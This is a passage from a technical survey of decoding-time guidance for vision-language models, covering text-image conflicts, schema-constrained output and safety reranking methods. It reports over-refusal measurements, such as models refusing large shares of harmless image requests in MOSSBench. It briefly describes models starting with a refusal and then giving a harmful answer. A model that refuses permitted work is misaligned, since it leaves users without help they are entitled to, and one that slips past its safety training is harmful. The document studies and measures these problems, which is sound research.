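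Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Modalities Conflict*, measured confidence for both sources. They varied the difficulty of the image by shrinking or partly covering an object, and the difficulty of the text by replacing a direct statement with a clue. The text might state that a square is blue, or that it has the colour of a morpho butterfly's wings. For each source alone, they calculated the entropy of the model's answer, which is low when one answer has most of the probability. If $H_t$ is the entropy from the text and $H_v$ the entropy from the image, the relative uncertainty of the text is

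$$\Delta H = \frac{2(H_t - H_v)}{H_t + H_v}$$

If the entropy is 0.3 for the text and 0.9 for the image, $\Delta H$ is −1, so the model is much surer of the text. In all six models, from the LLaVA and Qwen families, the probability of following the text fell steadily as $\Delta H$ rose.

The models differed in their balance point, the value of $\Delta H$ at which they followed the text and the image equally often. It was below zero for the Qwen models, so the text had to be clearly easier than the image before they followed it half the time. For the LLaVA models, it was near or above zero. A guidance strength chosen on one model may therefore be wrong for another, even on the same images.

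### When the question names the source

Deng and colleagues always wanted the answer from the image. In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) asked models either what the image showed or what the caption said. They paired photographs from five image datasets with randomly chosen false captions, such as a photo of a dog with the caption "A photo of a cat". They tested LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision, each with seven billion parameters.

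Conflict between the caption and the image lowered accuracy for almost every model and dataset, and in most errors the model answered from the source it wasn't asked about. Not all models favoured text. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision kept reporting the image, so they lost far more accuracy on questions about the caption than on questions about the image. Qwen2.5-VL could usually switch between sources. On Pascal VOC, a dataset of ordinary photographs, it correctly answered 91.7% of questions about the image and 86.0% of questions about the caption.

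CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were the exceptions. Qwen2.5-VL reported the caption correctly over 98% of the time on both, but it reported the image correctly only 34.5% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 31.4% on CIFAR-100. CIFAR pictures are 32 pixels wide, so weak visual evidence may be part of the reason. Hua and colleagues also grouped the model's internal representations by similarity, and the CIFAR-100 groups followed the captions even when the question was about the image. Across models, datasets and questions, accuracy correlated strongly (r = 0.94) with how much more clearly the groups followed the requested source than the other one.

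The researchers then looked for attention heads that influence which source the model reports. They multiplied the output of one head at a time on 100 conflicting pairs from Pascal VOC and found three types. Router heads favour whichever source the question asks about, while image heads favour the image and caption heads favour the caption, regardless of the question. The table shows Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on questions about the image after they multiplied one head's output by ten.

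| Dataset | Unchanged | Router head | Image head | Caption head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | 91.7% | 95.2% | 96.3% | 73.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.5% | 44.5% | 47.5% | 24.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 31.4% | 40.6% | 41.5% | 24.5% |
| ImageNet100 | 88.3% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 70.2% |
| CUB-Color (birds) | 59.4% | 60.8% | 63.1% | 40.3% |

Amplifying the caption head lowered accuracy on image questions by 7 to 19 points. This is direct evidence that pushing a model further towards text can make it misreport an image it would otherwise have described correctly. Amplifying the image head lowered accuracy on caption questions, from 86.0% to 55.0% on Pascal VOC. The router head is more promising because its effect depends on the request. It raised accuracy on image questions in every dataset tested, but its effect on caption questions ranged from a gain of 6.3 points on Pascal VOC to a loss of 4.9 on CUB-Color.

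### Guidance that pushes towards the text

Pan and colleagues tested added guidance on a larger scale. To find influential attention heads, they copied each head's output from a run with only the image or only the text into a run with both, and measured how much the answer changed. Ten examples from MC² were enough to choose 30 heads out of more than 1,000. Their software can steer the model toward either the image or the text by raising the attention scores of that source's tokens in those heads and lowering the scores of the other's.

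The table gives the share of answers on MC² that matched the image. The text was false in every column except the last, which had no text.

| Model | No steering | Steered to the text | Steered to the image | Image alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 47.3% | 1.3% | 79.5% | 85.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 32.7% | 4.7% | 59.8% | 84.4% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 33.5% | 3.4% | 61.0% | 86.8% |
| InternVL3-8B | 30.1% | 1.9% | 51.7% | 82.5% |

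Steering towards the text nearly eliminated answers based on the image, even where the model had strongly preferred the image. On another conflict benchmark, MMCD, Qwen3-VL-8B gave the image's answer 93.1% of the time without steering and never with it.

These interventions are extreme, though. In the most influential heads, the software adds almost 30 to the attention scores of text tokens and subtracts almost 30 from those of image tokens. Because the softmax is exponential, this increases the text's weight relative to the image by a factor of about $e^{60}$, leaving the image with almost no weight in those heads. The experiment shows that guidance can override the image, but not how often a $\gamma$ of 1.3 would do so. The effect was also smaller on PhD, a visual hallucination benchmark, where steering Qwen3-VL-8B towards conflicting text lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 58.0%.

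MARINE, a method from Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2024), is a closer comparison because it changes token scores, as classifier-free guidance does. In *Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models via Classifier-Free Guidance*, they used the DETR detector to list the objects in an image and added the list to the prompt as text. MARINE mixes the scores from passes with and without the list, using the formula above.

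On adversarial POPE questions, guidance with DETR's list of objects raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 79.0% to 90.2%. With a perfect list taken from the annotations, accuracy reached 96.1%. In short captions from the original LLaVA, 10.8% of mentioned objects were absent from the image without guidance, 7.1% with DETR's list and 3.1% with the perfect list. DETR missed some objects and falsely reported others, so comparing the two lists does not isolate the damage from false text.

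Zhao and colleagues also varied how confident DETR had to be before an object entered the list. Accepting doubtful detections tended to make LLaVA invent more objects but also mention more of the real ones. The coverage reward for candidate sentences produces the same trade-off. The experiment directly tests imperfect text guidance, with the kind of errors a real system would make. But MARINE keeps $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so the list never gets more weight than it would as ordinary prompt text, and the experiment does not show what happens when guidance amplifies the effect of a false list.

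Some indirect evidence comes from the opposite kind of guidance, such as VCD, which contrasts the normal image with a noisy one. Pan and colleagues tested VCD on four models and four conflict benchmarks. In all 16 combinations, it increased the share of answers that matched the image and reduced the share that matched the text. On MMCD, the share of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers that followed the text fell from 93.1% to 63.0%.

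Making sampling less random would not by itself explain that fall, because it would normally reinforce an answer the model already gave 93% of the time. More likely, noise in the image makes the model rely more on the false text, so subtracting the noisy pass removes some of the text's influence. VCD can therefore help when the prompt contradicts the image, even though it did not reliably reduce errors in ordinary captions. The result also suggests that subtracting a pass without the text would shift answers toward the false text, but the experiment did not test this.

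### When following the text is right

A model that always followed the image over the text would fail at many reasonable requests. If a user asks for a story in which the red car is blue, the model should call it blue. If a user asks what a caption says, the model should report its words accurately, even if the caption is false. If an image shows some other number of waterlilies, "Describe the four waterlilies" could be a request for fiction, but adding "in the image" makes it a request about the picture, so the model should correct the number.

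Text can also supply facts that the model cannot extract from the image. When Deng and colleagues provided correct descriptions, LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy on VQAv2 rose from 79.5% to 92.3%. On MC², matching text raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 85.4% to 94.5%. If that model's accuracy is 47.3% with false text, providing text raises its overall accuracy as long as fewer than about 19% of the texts are false.

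*Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) describes a test in which the image was misleading and the text supported the correct answer. Steering Qwen2.5-VL towards the text reduced its reliance on the image from 42.28% to 30.15%. The paper warns against treating this as greater robustness, because the steering changes which source the model relies on without changing its ability to identify the reliable one.

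Suppose a user corrects the model's reading of a blurred medicine label from 80 mg to 60 mg. If the model reads such labels correctly 70% of the time, the user is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, the image contributes 0.85 logits for 80 mg and the user's correction contributes 2.94 for 60 mg. The user's number is then about 89% likely to be right, assuming one of the two is. If the correction came from a web page that was right only 55% of the time, it would contribute 0.20 logits, and the model should keep its own reading. The right guidance strength therefore depends on how reliable the text is, which the model's confidence does not measure.

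Models may also give correct text too little weight. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick, 2026) studied conflicts between information in the prompt and facts memorised in training. Models tended to use the prompt's information when it concerned something named in text, but fell back on memorised facts when the same kind of thing appeared in an image. The researchers link this to the longer processing needed to recognise something in an image, which leaves the model less opportunity to suppress the memorised fact. In such cases, stronger guidance from a document could correct this weakness.

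### Adjusting the strength to the conflict

A fixed strength treats a harmless repetition and a direct contradiction alike. Pan and colleagues therefore developed an adaptive version of their steering. The model answers once from the image alone and once from the text alone, and a program measures the similarity $s$ between the two sets of scores for the most likely tokens. The steering strength is

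$$\alpha = \alpha_{\max}\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{\tau - s}{k}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which ranges from 0 to 1, $\tau$ is a similarity threshold and $k$ controls how sharply the strength changes around it. With $\tau = 0.5$, $k = 0.05$ and a maximum strength of 30, a similarity of 0.7 gives a strength of about 0.5, and a similarity of 0.3 gives 29.5. When the sources agree, the model can use both almost freely.

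The researchers set the threshold using 200 examples and varied how often the text contradicted the image. On Qwen3-VL-8B, adaptive steering kept most of the benefit of text that matched the image and resisted false text better than ordinary decoding. But someone has to specify which source to trust, because the similarity score can detect a contradiction but cannot distinguish a false caption from a user's valid correction.

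If the image is the trusted source, the earlier table also suggests a simpler method. Removing the false text worked better than steering towards the image on all four models, so a program could use both sources when they agree and the image-only answer when they conflict. For Qwen3-VL-8B, with 10% false texts and perfect conflict detection, this would give about 93.6% accuracy, compared with 93.0% for steering and 89.8% for ordinary decoding. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that switching to a single source may be a strong alternative in their tests. Steering would have a clearer advantage if the text were partly right, but their benchmarks do not test that.

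Other adaptive rules build in a decision about which source to trust. The method in *ONLY* (2025) computes a second set of logits with the influence of text strengthened. Like VEGD, it subtracts them if the two sets of probabilities differ strongly and adds them otherwise. The text therefore loses influence when it changes the prediction most, which is useful against a false caption but harmful when the text corrects a misread image. In their survey, Wang and colleagues also mention adaptive contrastive decoding, which is intended for noisy or imperfect context.

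Training can teach the model to judge the text instead. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-NeXT-7B on 1,000 examples that included correct, false and irrelevant text. Its accuracy with false text rose from 28.7% to 71.3%, while its accuracy with correct text fell from 92.3% to 87.6%. The gain outweighs the loss unless false text is very rare, but the gains were much smaller on MathVista.

Disabling three to ten attention heads, a narrower change to the model, also reduced false copying. In the counting experiment, the share of answers that repeated the false number fell from 42.6% to 1.4% on LLaVA-OneVision-7B and from 56.5% to 3.2% on Qwen2-VL-7B. The models still repeated a true sentence on request at least 96% of the time. The researchers did not test whether the models could still accept a valid correction.

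When neither source is clearly reliable, the model could report the conflict instead of choosing between them. Hua and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the models' internal representations to detect whether an image and its caption agreed. On Pascal VOC, accuracy was close to 100% in the final layers, so the models represented the conflict even when their answers did not mention it. Real conflicts are often subtler than a dog labelled as a cat, and a classifier trained on such obvious mismatches might miss them.

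Classifier-free guidance already computes scores with and without the text, so comparing them is a simple way to check for conflicts. If the guided answer is "blue" but the pass without the note favours "red", a program could reply that the note gives the colour as blue but the car looks red. This would be easiest for short factual answers. In a long caption, the two passes might prefer different words for the same thing, and the program would need to ignore those differences. The check would also flag valid corrections, so it could not determine which source was right, but the user would know that they disagree.

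## Required formats and safety scores

False text in the prompt changes an answer only if it influences the model more than the image does. A required format can override the image completely, because it removes words from the model's choices instead of making them less likely. Safety guidance usually only makes outputs more or less likely, but many safety scorers never receive the image, so their scores can't reflect whether it makes a request dangerous or harmless.

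### Masking tokens that would break the format

Programs that store a model's output usually need it in a fixed format such as JSON, which arranges data in named fields. A schema lists the fields and the kind of value each may hold, and format-constrained decoding enforces the schema during generation. Many tools for running models use the term "guided decoding" for this, a narrower meaning than in Wang and colleagues' survey.

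The software first converts the schema into a grammar that determines which tokens may come next at any point. If $A_t$ is the set of permitted tokens at step $t$, the new probabilities are

$$p'(w) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p(w)}{\sum_{w' \in A_t} p(w')} & \text{if } w \in A_t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A format mask sets the probabilities of forbidden tokens to zero and scales up the rest proportionally so that they sum to 1. It can remove even the most probable token, unlike the plausibility constraint in contrastive decoding, which also removes tokens but always keeps the most probable one.

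Masking makes output fit a schema more reliably. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) tested text-only models on 100 requests for JSON. For every model, output fit the schema most often with a grammar built from that schema, less often with a general JSON grammar, and least often with unconstrained decoding.

*Seeing What Matters, Verifying What Pays* (2026) points out, however, that with documents the schema fixes only the field names and structure, while the values depend on particular regions of the page. A mask can make the model write "date" in the right place, but the model still has to read the date from the page.

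### A receipt with an unreadable date

Suppose a user photographs a receipt on which the year has faded, and asks what it was. The model assigns a probability of 0.90 to "not visible", 0.06 to "2023" and 0.04 to "2024". For simplicity, each answer here is a single token.

| Answer | No constraint | Schema demands a year | Schema also allows "not visible" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not visible" | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
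| "2023" | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| "2024" | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.04 |

If the schema requires a year, the mask removes "not visible" and multiplies the other two probabilities by ten. Greedy decoding then outputs "2023", which fits the schema but isn't supported by the image. Its probability of 0.60 is also misleading, because it is conditional on the output being one of the two years. Allowing "not visible" restores the original probabilities, and greedy decoding outputs "not visible" instead.

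An empty value helps only if the model is likely to use it. Many schemas represent a missing value as `null`, which the model might not output without being prompted to. Suppose it splits the 0.90 into 0.88 for "not visible" and 0.02 for `null`. A schema that allows only years and `null` removes the 0.88, and renormalizing gives `null` 0.17, "2023" 0.50 and "2024" 0.33. Greedy decoding still outputs an invented year. The prompt should tell the model to write `null` when it can't read a value, so that most of the 0.90 goes to `null`.

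The software could also record how much probability the permitted tokens had before rescaling. Here the total is 0.10 when the schema requires a year, which is a reason to have a person check the field. But a low total doesn't prove that the year is unreadable, because the model may have preferred another format, such as "March 2023".

This example is derived from invented probabilities and is not an experimental result. *14 Examples of How LLMs Can Transform Materials Science and Chemistry* (2023) demonstrates a similar failure with text tables. The researchers gave an OpenAI model a table and a schema that didn't fit the table. With constrained generation, the model put the table's values into the wrong schema. Without the constraint, it wrote a new schema that suited the table.

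### Valid output is not necessarily correct

*ExtractBench* (2026) tests how well models extract structured data from complex documents. Without enforced schemas, stray commas and cut-off JSON accounted for 39% of errors. Constrained decoding should in principle eliminate these errors. Yet GPT-5's pass rate on credit agreements fell from 86.9% to 70.0% in structured mode, even though the output was valid JSON.

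The paper suggests that following a grammar over thousands of tokens may compete with attention to the document. The drop doesn't prove this, since a commercial structured mode may differ from ordinary prompting in other ways. The paper also notes that a strict schema leaves "no room for graceful degradation", which describes the receipt well.

Capable models may gain little from a format constraint. In *From Pixels to Structure* (2026), Gemma-3, Phi-3.5-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL produced valid JSON about 95% to 100% of the time, so masking could raise that rate by at most about five percentage points. The gain could be much larger for older or more specialised models such as Donut and Florence-2, which produced valid JSON far less often even after fine-tuning.

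A grammar doesn't guarantee a finished answer either. *Lot Machine* (2026) describes extracting data from German auction catalogues, which use dotted lines to connect descriptions to prices. Gemini models got stuck copying the dots until the researchers added an instruction to the prompt to ignore them. If a schema allows text of any length, another dot is always valid, so the mask can't stop the loop.

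### Adding safety to the token scores

Safety guidance aims to prevent harmful answers, including answers to prompts written to get past a model's safety training. Images can make that training less effective. Ding, Li and Zhang (2024) suggest in *ETA* that this happens because language models learn safe behaviour from word tokens, and visual tokens are very different. When they replaced each visual token with the nearest word token, the rate of unsafe answers fell by 7%. But the replacement also discards visual detail, so the rate may have fallen because the model understood less of the image.

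Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Immune*, add a safety reward at every token. For each of the ten candidate tokens, the method computes

$$g_w = \log p(w \mid v, x, y_{<t}) + \frac{1}{\alpha}\, Q(w)$$

where $Q(w)$ is the expected safety reward of the finished answer if the model writes $w$ next. A softmax turns these scores into probabilities. Because $\alpha$ divides the reward, smaller values make the guidance stronger.

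Suppose the model is about to answer a harmful request and gives "Sure" a probability of 0.80 and "Sorry" 0.20. If their expected rewards are −1 and 1, the probability of "Sorry" rises to 65% at the default $\alpha$ of 1, and to 93% when $\alpha$ is 0.5. The method can't select a refusal if none of the ten candidates is a refusal word.

The reward comes from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained on text preferences. Finished answers are easiest to score, but Immune has to score each token before the rest of the answer is generated. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) cites earlier work showing that reward models trained on full answers are generally unsuited to partial ones. This matters for safety because an answer can begin with a refusal and then become harmful. When Ding and colleagues made a model start with a cautious phrase, it often declined,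 wrote "However" and then gave the harmful answer.

*CoCA* (Gao, Pi and colleagues, 2024) uses classifier-free guidance to amplify the effect of a safety instruction, without a separate reward model. Its default setting corresponds to a $\gamma$ of 5, far above the 1.3 that worked best in Prompt Highlighter. The passes with and without the instruction both include the image, so CoCA can respond to danger in the image if the model recognises it.

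Ghosal and colleagues compared the two methods with AdaShield, which adds safety text to the prompt. They sampled three responses to each harmful request and counted a failure if any of the three was harmful. The table shows their averages for harmful answers and for general ability on MM-Vet, and the seconds per response for two of the models.

| Method | Requests with a harmful answer | MM-Vet score | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen-VL |
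|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added guidance | 52.56% | 34.07 | 3.52 s | 1.91 s |
| AdaShield | 24.63% | 27.25 | 3.62 s | 2.01 s |
| CoCA | 35.03% | 31.25 | 7.02 s | 7.43 s |
| Immune | 11.51% | 33.75 | 4.98 s | 4.57 s |

Immune has the lowest rate of harmful answers and loses almost no ordinary ability, but it takes 41% longer on LLaVA-1.5 and more than twice as long on Qwen-VL. Its results also vary widely between models, which the averages don't show. On one set of harmful requests, Immune lowered the rate from 60.3% to 2.5% on LLaVA-1.6, but only from 70.6% to 32.9% on the 13-billion-parameter MiniGPT-4.

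CoCA's results differ across studies and models. Gao and colleagues report that it reduced the rate of harmful answers on FigStep, a set of 500 harmful requests, from 76.0% to 42.7% on the seven-billion-parameter LLaVA. When Ghosal and colleagues ran it on Qwen-VL, the same rate rose from 24.0% to 43.9%.

### When a better instruction becomes a worse guide

Gao and colleagues also found that amplifying an instruction can reverse its effect. They compared a short principle, which told the model to be harmless and not to help with illegal activities, with a longer one that listed examples of such activities. These are LLaVA-7B's rates of harmful answers to requests about illegal activity, on one type of image:

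| Safety principle | None | In the prompt | Amplified by CoCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 52.5% | 36.0% | 17.5% |
| Detailed | 52.5% | 41.2% | 54.6% |

Putting the detailed principle in the prompt made the model safer, but amplifying it made the model slightly less safe than using no principle. The same happened with hate speech, where the rate was 36.1% with no principle, 22.0% with the principle in the prompt, and 38.7% with amplification. The researchers suggest that a complex principle produces a confusing difference between the two passes. The published formula also has no plausibility constraint to keep out unlikely words.

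Their tests of ordinary ability were mostly reassuring. LLaVA's score on MM-Vet rose from 31.6 to 32.8, and its accuracy on two sets of questions about images fell by less than a point. But on MME, its score for reasoning tasks dropped by a tenth, from 355.7 to 319.3. The total MME score partly hides this drop because it fell only from 1,726.9 to 1,704.8.

### Checking first, then reranking

ETA leaves most answers unchanged. It first checks the image by measuring its CLIP similarity to a text that lists unsafe categories. The vision-language model then answers as usual, and a text-only reward model scores the answer. ETA returns this answer unless both checks indicate danger.

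If both do, the model starts again with a phrase such as "As an AI assistant,". It then writes five candidates for each sentence, and the program keeps the one with the highest score. The score measures only safety for the first sentence and combines safety with CLIP similarity to the image for later ones. The similarity score steers the model towards advice about the picture instead of a generic refusal.

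Requiring warnings from two checks reduces false alarms but lets more harmful cases through. Suppose each check catches 80% of harmful cases and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. If their errors are independent, both checks will flag 1% of harmless cases and 64% of harmful ones.

On SPA-VL, a benchmark of harmful requests with images, ETA lowered the rate of unsafe answers from 46.0% to 17.0% on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The cautious opening alone lowered it to 30.9%, and the sentence search alone lowered it to 32.1%. Including CLIP similarity in the search left the unsafe rate almost unchanged (16.6% without it, 17.0% with it) and raised the helpfulness grade from 8.38 to 8.50 out of 10.

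Accuracy on ordinary image questions barely changed. On VQAv2 it stayed at 78.51%, and on TextVQA it fell from 58.20% to 58.15%. Average response time rose from 0.23 to 0.28 seconds on MMBench and from 0.22 to 0.36 seconds on a set of science questions. These tests mainly show that ordinary questions rarely trigger the search. A flagged request would take longer, because the model has to write a second answer and generate five candidates for each sentence.

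### The same words with a different picture

A text-only scorer gives the same question and answer the same score, whatever the image shows. Suppose a user asks "How do I run faster?" and the model replies with a sprint exercise. The exercise is reasonable if the photograph shows a park, but dangerous if it shows the edge of a cliff. The scorer must therefore either allow dangerous advice at the cliff or block harmless advice in the park.

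The second error is an over-refusal, which *OR-Bench* (2024) defines as declining to help when a safe and plausible answer is possible. A stricter scorer only trades one error for the other. If a system refuses a share $q$ of questions from the text alone, it is right about unsafe images with probability $q$ and about safe ones with probability $1-q$, so its average accuracy on matched pairs is 50% for any $q$.

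The answer can sometimes give the scorer the missing information. Even a text-only reward model can recognise the danger in "Sprint along the cliff edge", but only because the answer mentions the cliff. A general reward model may rely on wording because its training made that easy, while a text-only safety scorer has to rely on wording because it receives no image.

ETA's separate image check doesn't fully solve this. A photograph of a cliff contains nothing from a list of unsafe categories, and a sprint exercise is harmless as text. Both could pass their checks even though the combination is dangerous. A scorer has to score the request, the answer and the image together to catch this.

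### How often models refuse harmless requests

*MOSSBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) measures over-refusal with 300 harmless requests about images. A third involve something that only looks dangerous, such as a dinosaur model in an exhibition. Another third show harm in order to oppose it, as in a poster against domestic violence. The rest seem harmful only if they are read in an unlikely way. In one, a girl holds a parrot and the user asks whether it is safe to "put it in a cage", meaning the parrot.

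The researchers tested 20 models. The web version of Claude 3 Opus refused 76.3% of the harmless requests and Gemini Advanced refused 63.7%, while GPT-4o refused 2%. Claude 3 Opus refused only 30.7% through its programming interface, so the instructions or filters around a model may matter as much as the model. The researchers also made harmful versions of the requests and found that models that refused more of the harmful requests tended to refuse more of the harmless ones too. These models date from 2024, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

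Some of these errors come from using the image badly rather than ignoring it. A text-only scorer might misread "it" in the parrot question, but only a model that processes the image could refuse because of the dinosaur. The benchmark also includes some doubtful cases. For 9% of the requests, most of the five human reviewers thought that an answer would have to include harmful content.

### Measuring both errors together

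Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Aware Contrastive Decoding for Contextual Safety in Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested for both missed dangers and over-refusals using MOSSBench and MSSBench, which pairs the same question with a safe and an unsafe image. Their method, SafeCoDe, adjusts the scores for the first few tokens in two ways. First, it subtracts the scores the model produces with a noisy image, as VCD does, to reduce the influence of the text. Second, it raises the scores of words that begin a refusal if a judge model classifies the situation as unsafe, and lowers them if the judge classifies it as safe. The judge's classification is based on the question, the image and a caption.

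The table shows how often each system responded correctly to MSSBench's conversational questions, then how often it refused MOSSBench's harmless requests. DPP, like AdaShield, adds safety text to the prompt.

| Model and method | Correct, safe image | Correct, unsafe image | Average | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 99.5% | 2.5% | 51.0% | 7.3% |
| with DPP | 71.1% | 32.3% | 51.7% | 32.7% |
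| with AdaShield | 85.8% | 16.2% | 51.0% | 27.0% |
| with SafeCoDe | 97.3% | 30.1% | 63.7% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 95.3% | 12.8% | 54.0% | 23.7% |
| with DPP | 71.0% | 55.4% | 63.2% | 37.3% |
| with AdaShield | 81.7% | 31.8% | 56.8% | 37.0% |
| with SafeCoDe | 94.0% | 37.0% | 65.5% | 6.3% |

On LLaVA, AdaShield gained 13.7 points on unsafe images and lost 13.7 on safe ones, as expected from a system that refuses more often regardless of the image. DPP had a similar effect on LLaVA but raised the average on Qwen3-VL, so the larger model must have used the image to some extent. SafeCoDe raised the average on both models and refused fewer harmless requests, but still missed about 63% of the dangerous situations on Qwen3-VL and 70% on LLaVA.

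Liu and colleagues also replaced the images with blank ones and found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B's overall accuracy on MSSBench barely changed (52.29% with the images, 52.27% without). They conclude that its refusals depend mainly on text. The model recognised only 7.3% of unsafe conversational cases even with the original images, which weakens the test, because a model that almost never refuses will score about the same with or without them.

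On Qwen3-VL, the two parts of SafeCoDe, the judge and the noisy pass, helped with different tasks. Without the judge, the method still handled 37.3% of unsafe conversational cases correctly, but on questions about what a household robot or similar assistant should do, the share handled correctly fell from 35.6% to 12.2%. Without the noisy pass, refusals of harmless requests rose from 6.3% to 10.7%.

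The system doesn't need a powerful outside judge, but a weak judge removes much of the benefit. The main tests used GPT-4o, a stronger model, as the judge. With Qwen3-VL as its own judge, the system still recognised 32.7% of unsafe conversational cases and refused 7.7% of harmless requests. With a three-billion-parameter judge, it recognised only 19.6% of the unsafe cases and refused 14.8% of the harmless requests.

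SafeCoDe took 1.15 to 1.24 times as long as ordinary generation on Qwen3-VL. Like Immune and CoCA, it needs access to token scores, which rules out many commercial models. The researchers add that the method controls only whether the model refuses, so a correct refusal may still be short and formulaic. In the cliff example, a useful answer would explain the danger and suggest somewhere safer to run.

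## Whether guided models follow the user's instructions better

Hallucination tests don't check whether an answer did what the user asked, so they can miss accurate descriptions that ignore the request and correct refusals that are unhelpful.

### What would count as evidence

A direct test would run one model on the same images and instructions with and without guidance. It would then score each answer on the share of the user's requirements it meets and on whether the image supports its claims. A test of reranking should also include a random pick from the same candidates, to separate the effect of the scorer from the effect of the sampling settings.

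A score that averages instruction-following and accuracy can rise even when the model follows instructions less often. Suppose that without guidance 60% of answers meet every requirement and 60% are accurate, while with guidance 50% meet every requirement and 80% are accurate. The average rises from 60% to 65%. Even if the two rates are reported separately, the share of guided answers that are both compliant and accurate could be anywhere from 30% to 50%, so researchers need both scores for each answer.

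### Benchmarks for instructions about images

Tests of instruction following are fairly new for images. *VCIFBench* (2026), a benchmark of instructions about video, describes multimodal instruction following as less developed than the text-only kind. *MIA-Bench* (Qian, Ye and colleagues, 2024) pairs 400 images with multi-part instructions. GPT-4o scores each part, and the parts' weights add up to 10.

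In one instruction, the model must imagine being the dog in the picture and list two objects the dog can see without moving its head, using bullet points and no more than 20 words. GPT-4o named a car that the dog couldn't see, InternVL-Chat-V1.5 listed three objects, and XComposer2 left out the bullet points. All three responses scored 8, although only GPT-4o's mistake was about the image.

Scores for each kind of requirement are more informative than the overall score. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 62.2% overall, 78.0% on description and 68.6% on length limits. But the description score covers detail and relevance as well as accuracy, so guidance that made answers more accurate but less detailed might leave it unchanged.

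According to Xiao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *MM-IFEval-Pro*, MM-IFEval tests both constraints on the text and constraints that depend on perceiving the image. When they trained InternVL3.5-8B to follow instructions, its score on the text constraints rose from 51.6% to 55.9%, while its perception score went from 34% to 33%. A model can therefore become better at following text constraints without becoming better at reading the image.

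Their own benchmark has 1,279 Chinese and English test items with an average of three constraints each. Programs check the constraints, for example by counting words or sentences, so the results don't depend on a judge's opinion. However, a description with the right number of sentences passes the sentence count even if it is false.

One group of items tests compliance and accuracy together. The image contains a written task, such as classifying a restaurant review, and the user asks the model only to copy the text. Qwen3-VL-8B answered "Negative" instead of copying it. An answer passes if its edit distance from the correct text, relative to length, is below 0.1. Including these items lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's score from 81.2% to 78.7% and MiMo-VL-7B's from 71.4% to 64.7%. Guidance that amplifies the image's influence could help or hurt here, because the text to copy is also the distracting task.

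*Empowering Reliable Visual-Centric Instruction Following in MLLMs* (He, Ju and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the test described above. It shows that an answer written without the image can pass a test of text constraints while describing the picture wrongly. Its benchmark, VC-IFEval, has 300 items with constraints that depend on the image, such as describing only the pedestrians in a busy street. GPT-4o judges whether an answer meets the constraints. The evaluation also compares that answer with one the tested model wrote without the image, to see whether the image improved compliance.

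The final VC-IFEval score averages constraint accuracy and image influence, so models with different strengths can get the same score. A model with 80% on constraints and 50% on image influence gets 65%, as does one with 60% and 70%. A high image influence score also doesn't guarantee accuracy, because an answer can improve on a blind guess and still contain a false detail. Evaluations of guided decoding would be better if they reported the two parts separately and checked each factual claim.

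All three groups improved instruction following by training the model further. Xiao and colleagues, for instance, raised Qwen3-VL-8B from 78.7% to 89.3% on their benchmark. These gains show that models can learn to follow such instructions, but not that guidance during decoding would have the same effect.

### Guidance compared with asking

*Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* compares asking a model for an accurate caption with guiding it using the accuracy and coverage rewards. The basic prompt was for a description "in detail" with LLaVA-1.5 and "in a few sentences" with Llama-3.2-Vision.

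For the prompting baseline, the researchers added "Provide an accurate and objective description, focusing on verifiable visual elements", with colours, textures, shapes and compositions as examples. The prompt ended with "Avoid making assumptions, inferences, or introducing information not present in the image". The model used greedy decoding. The table shows results for COCO images, and $w$ is the weight on the accuracy reward.

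| Model and method | Absent objects among those mentioned | Captions with an absent object | Object recall | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, greedy | 15.05% | 48.94% | 81.30% | 90 |
| with the added request | 13.50% | 44.00% | 80.38% | 93 |
| with guidance, $w = 1$ | 4.53% | 18.19% | 76.04% | 96 |
| with guidance, $w = 0.25$ | 7.67% | 32.63% | 81.56% | 105 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, greedy | 5.82% | 20.52% | 71.45% | 92 |
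| with the added request | 6.14% | 25.24% | 71.92% | 160 |
| with guidance, $w = 1$ | 4.38% | 15.50% | 69.54% | 87 |
| with guidance, $w = 0.5$ | 4.76% | 16.75% | 71.47% | 88 |

On LLaVA-1.5, guidance reduced mentions of absent objects much more than the added request did, which helped only a little. Mentioning fewer objects overall doesn't fully explain this difference, because at $w = 0.25$ guidance had slightly higher recall than the added request and a rate of absent objects 5.8 points lower.

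On Llama-3.2-Vision, the request made captions about 75% longer and more likely to contain an error. The share of mentioned objects that were absent from the image barely changed, so most of the additional faulty captions probably come from the extra length. On AMBER, that share fell from 6.1% to 5.5%, while the proportion of captions with an error rose from 35.4% to 39.4%.

The longer captions had almost the same object recall, so the extra text may have described colours and textures, as the prompt asked, which CHAIR doesn't measure. The model may therefore have followed the added request without hallucinating less. The request also conflicted with the original instruction to write a few sentences, so this prompt is a poor test of how much prompting can reduce hallucination.

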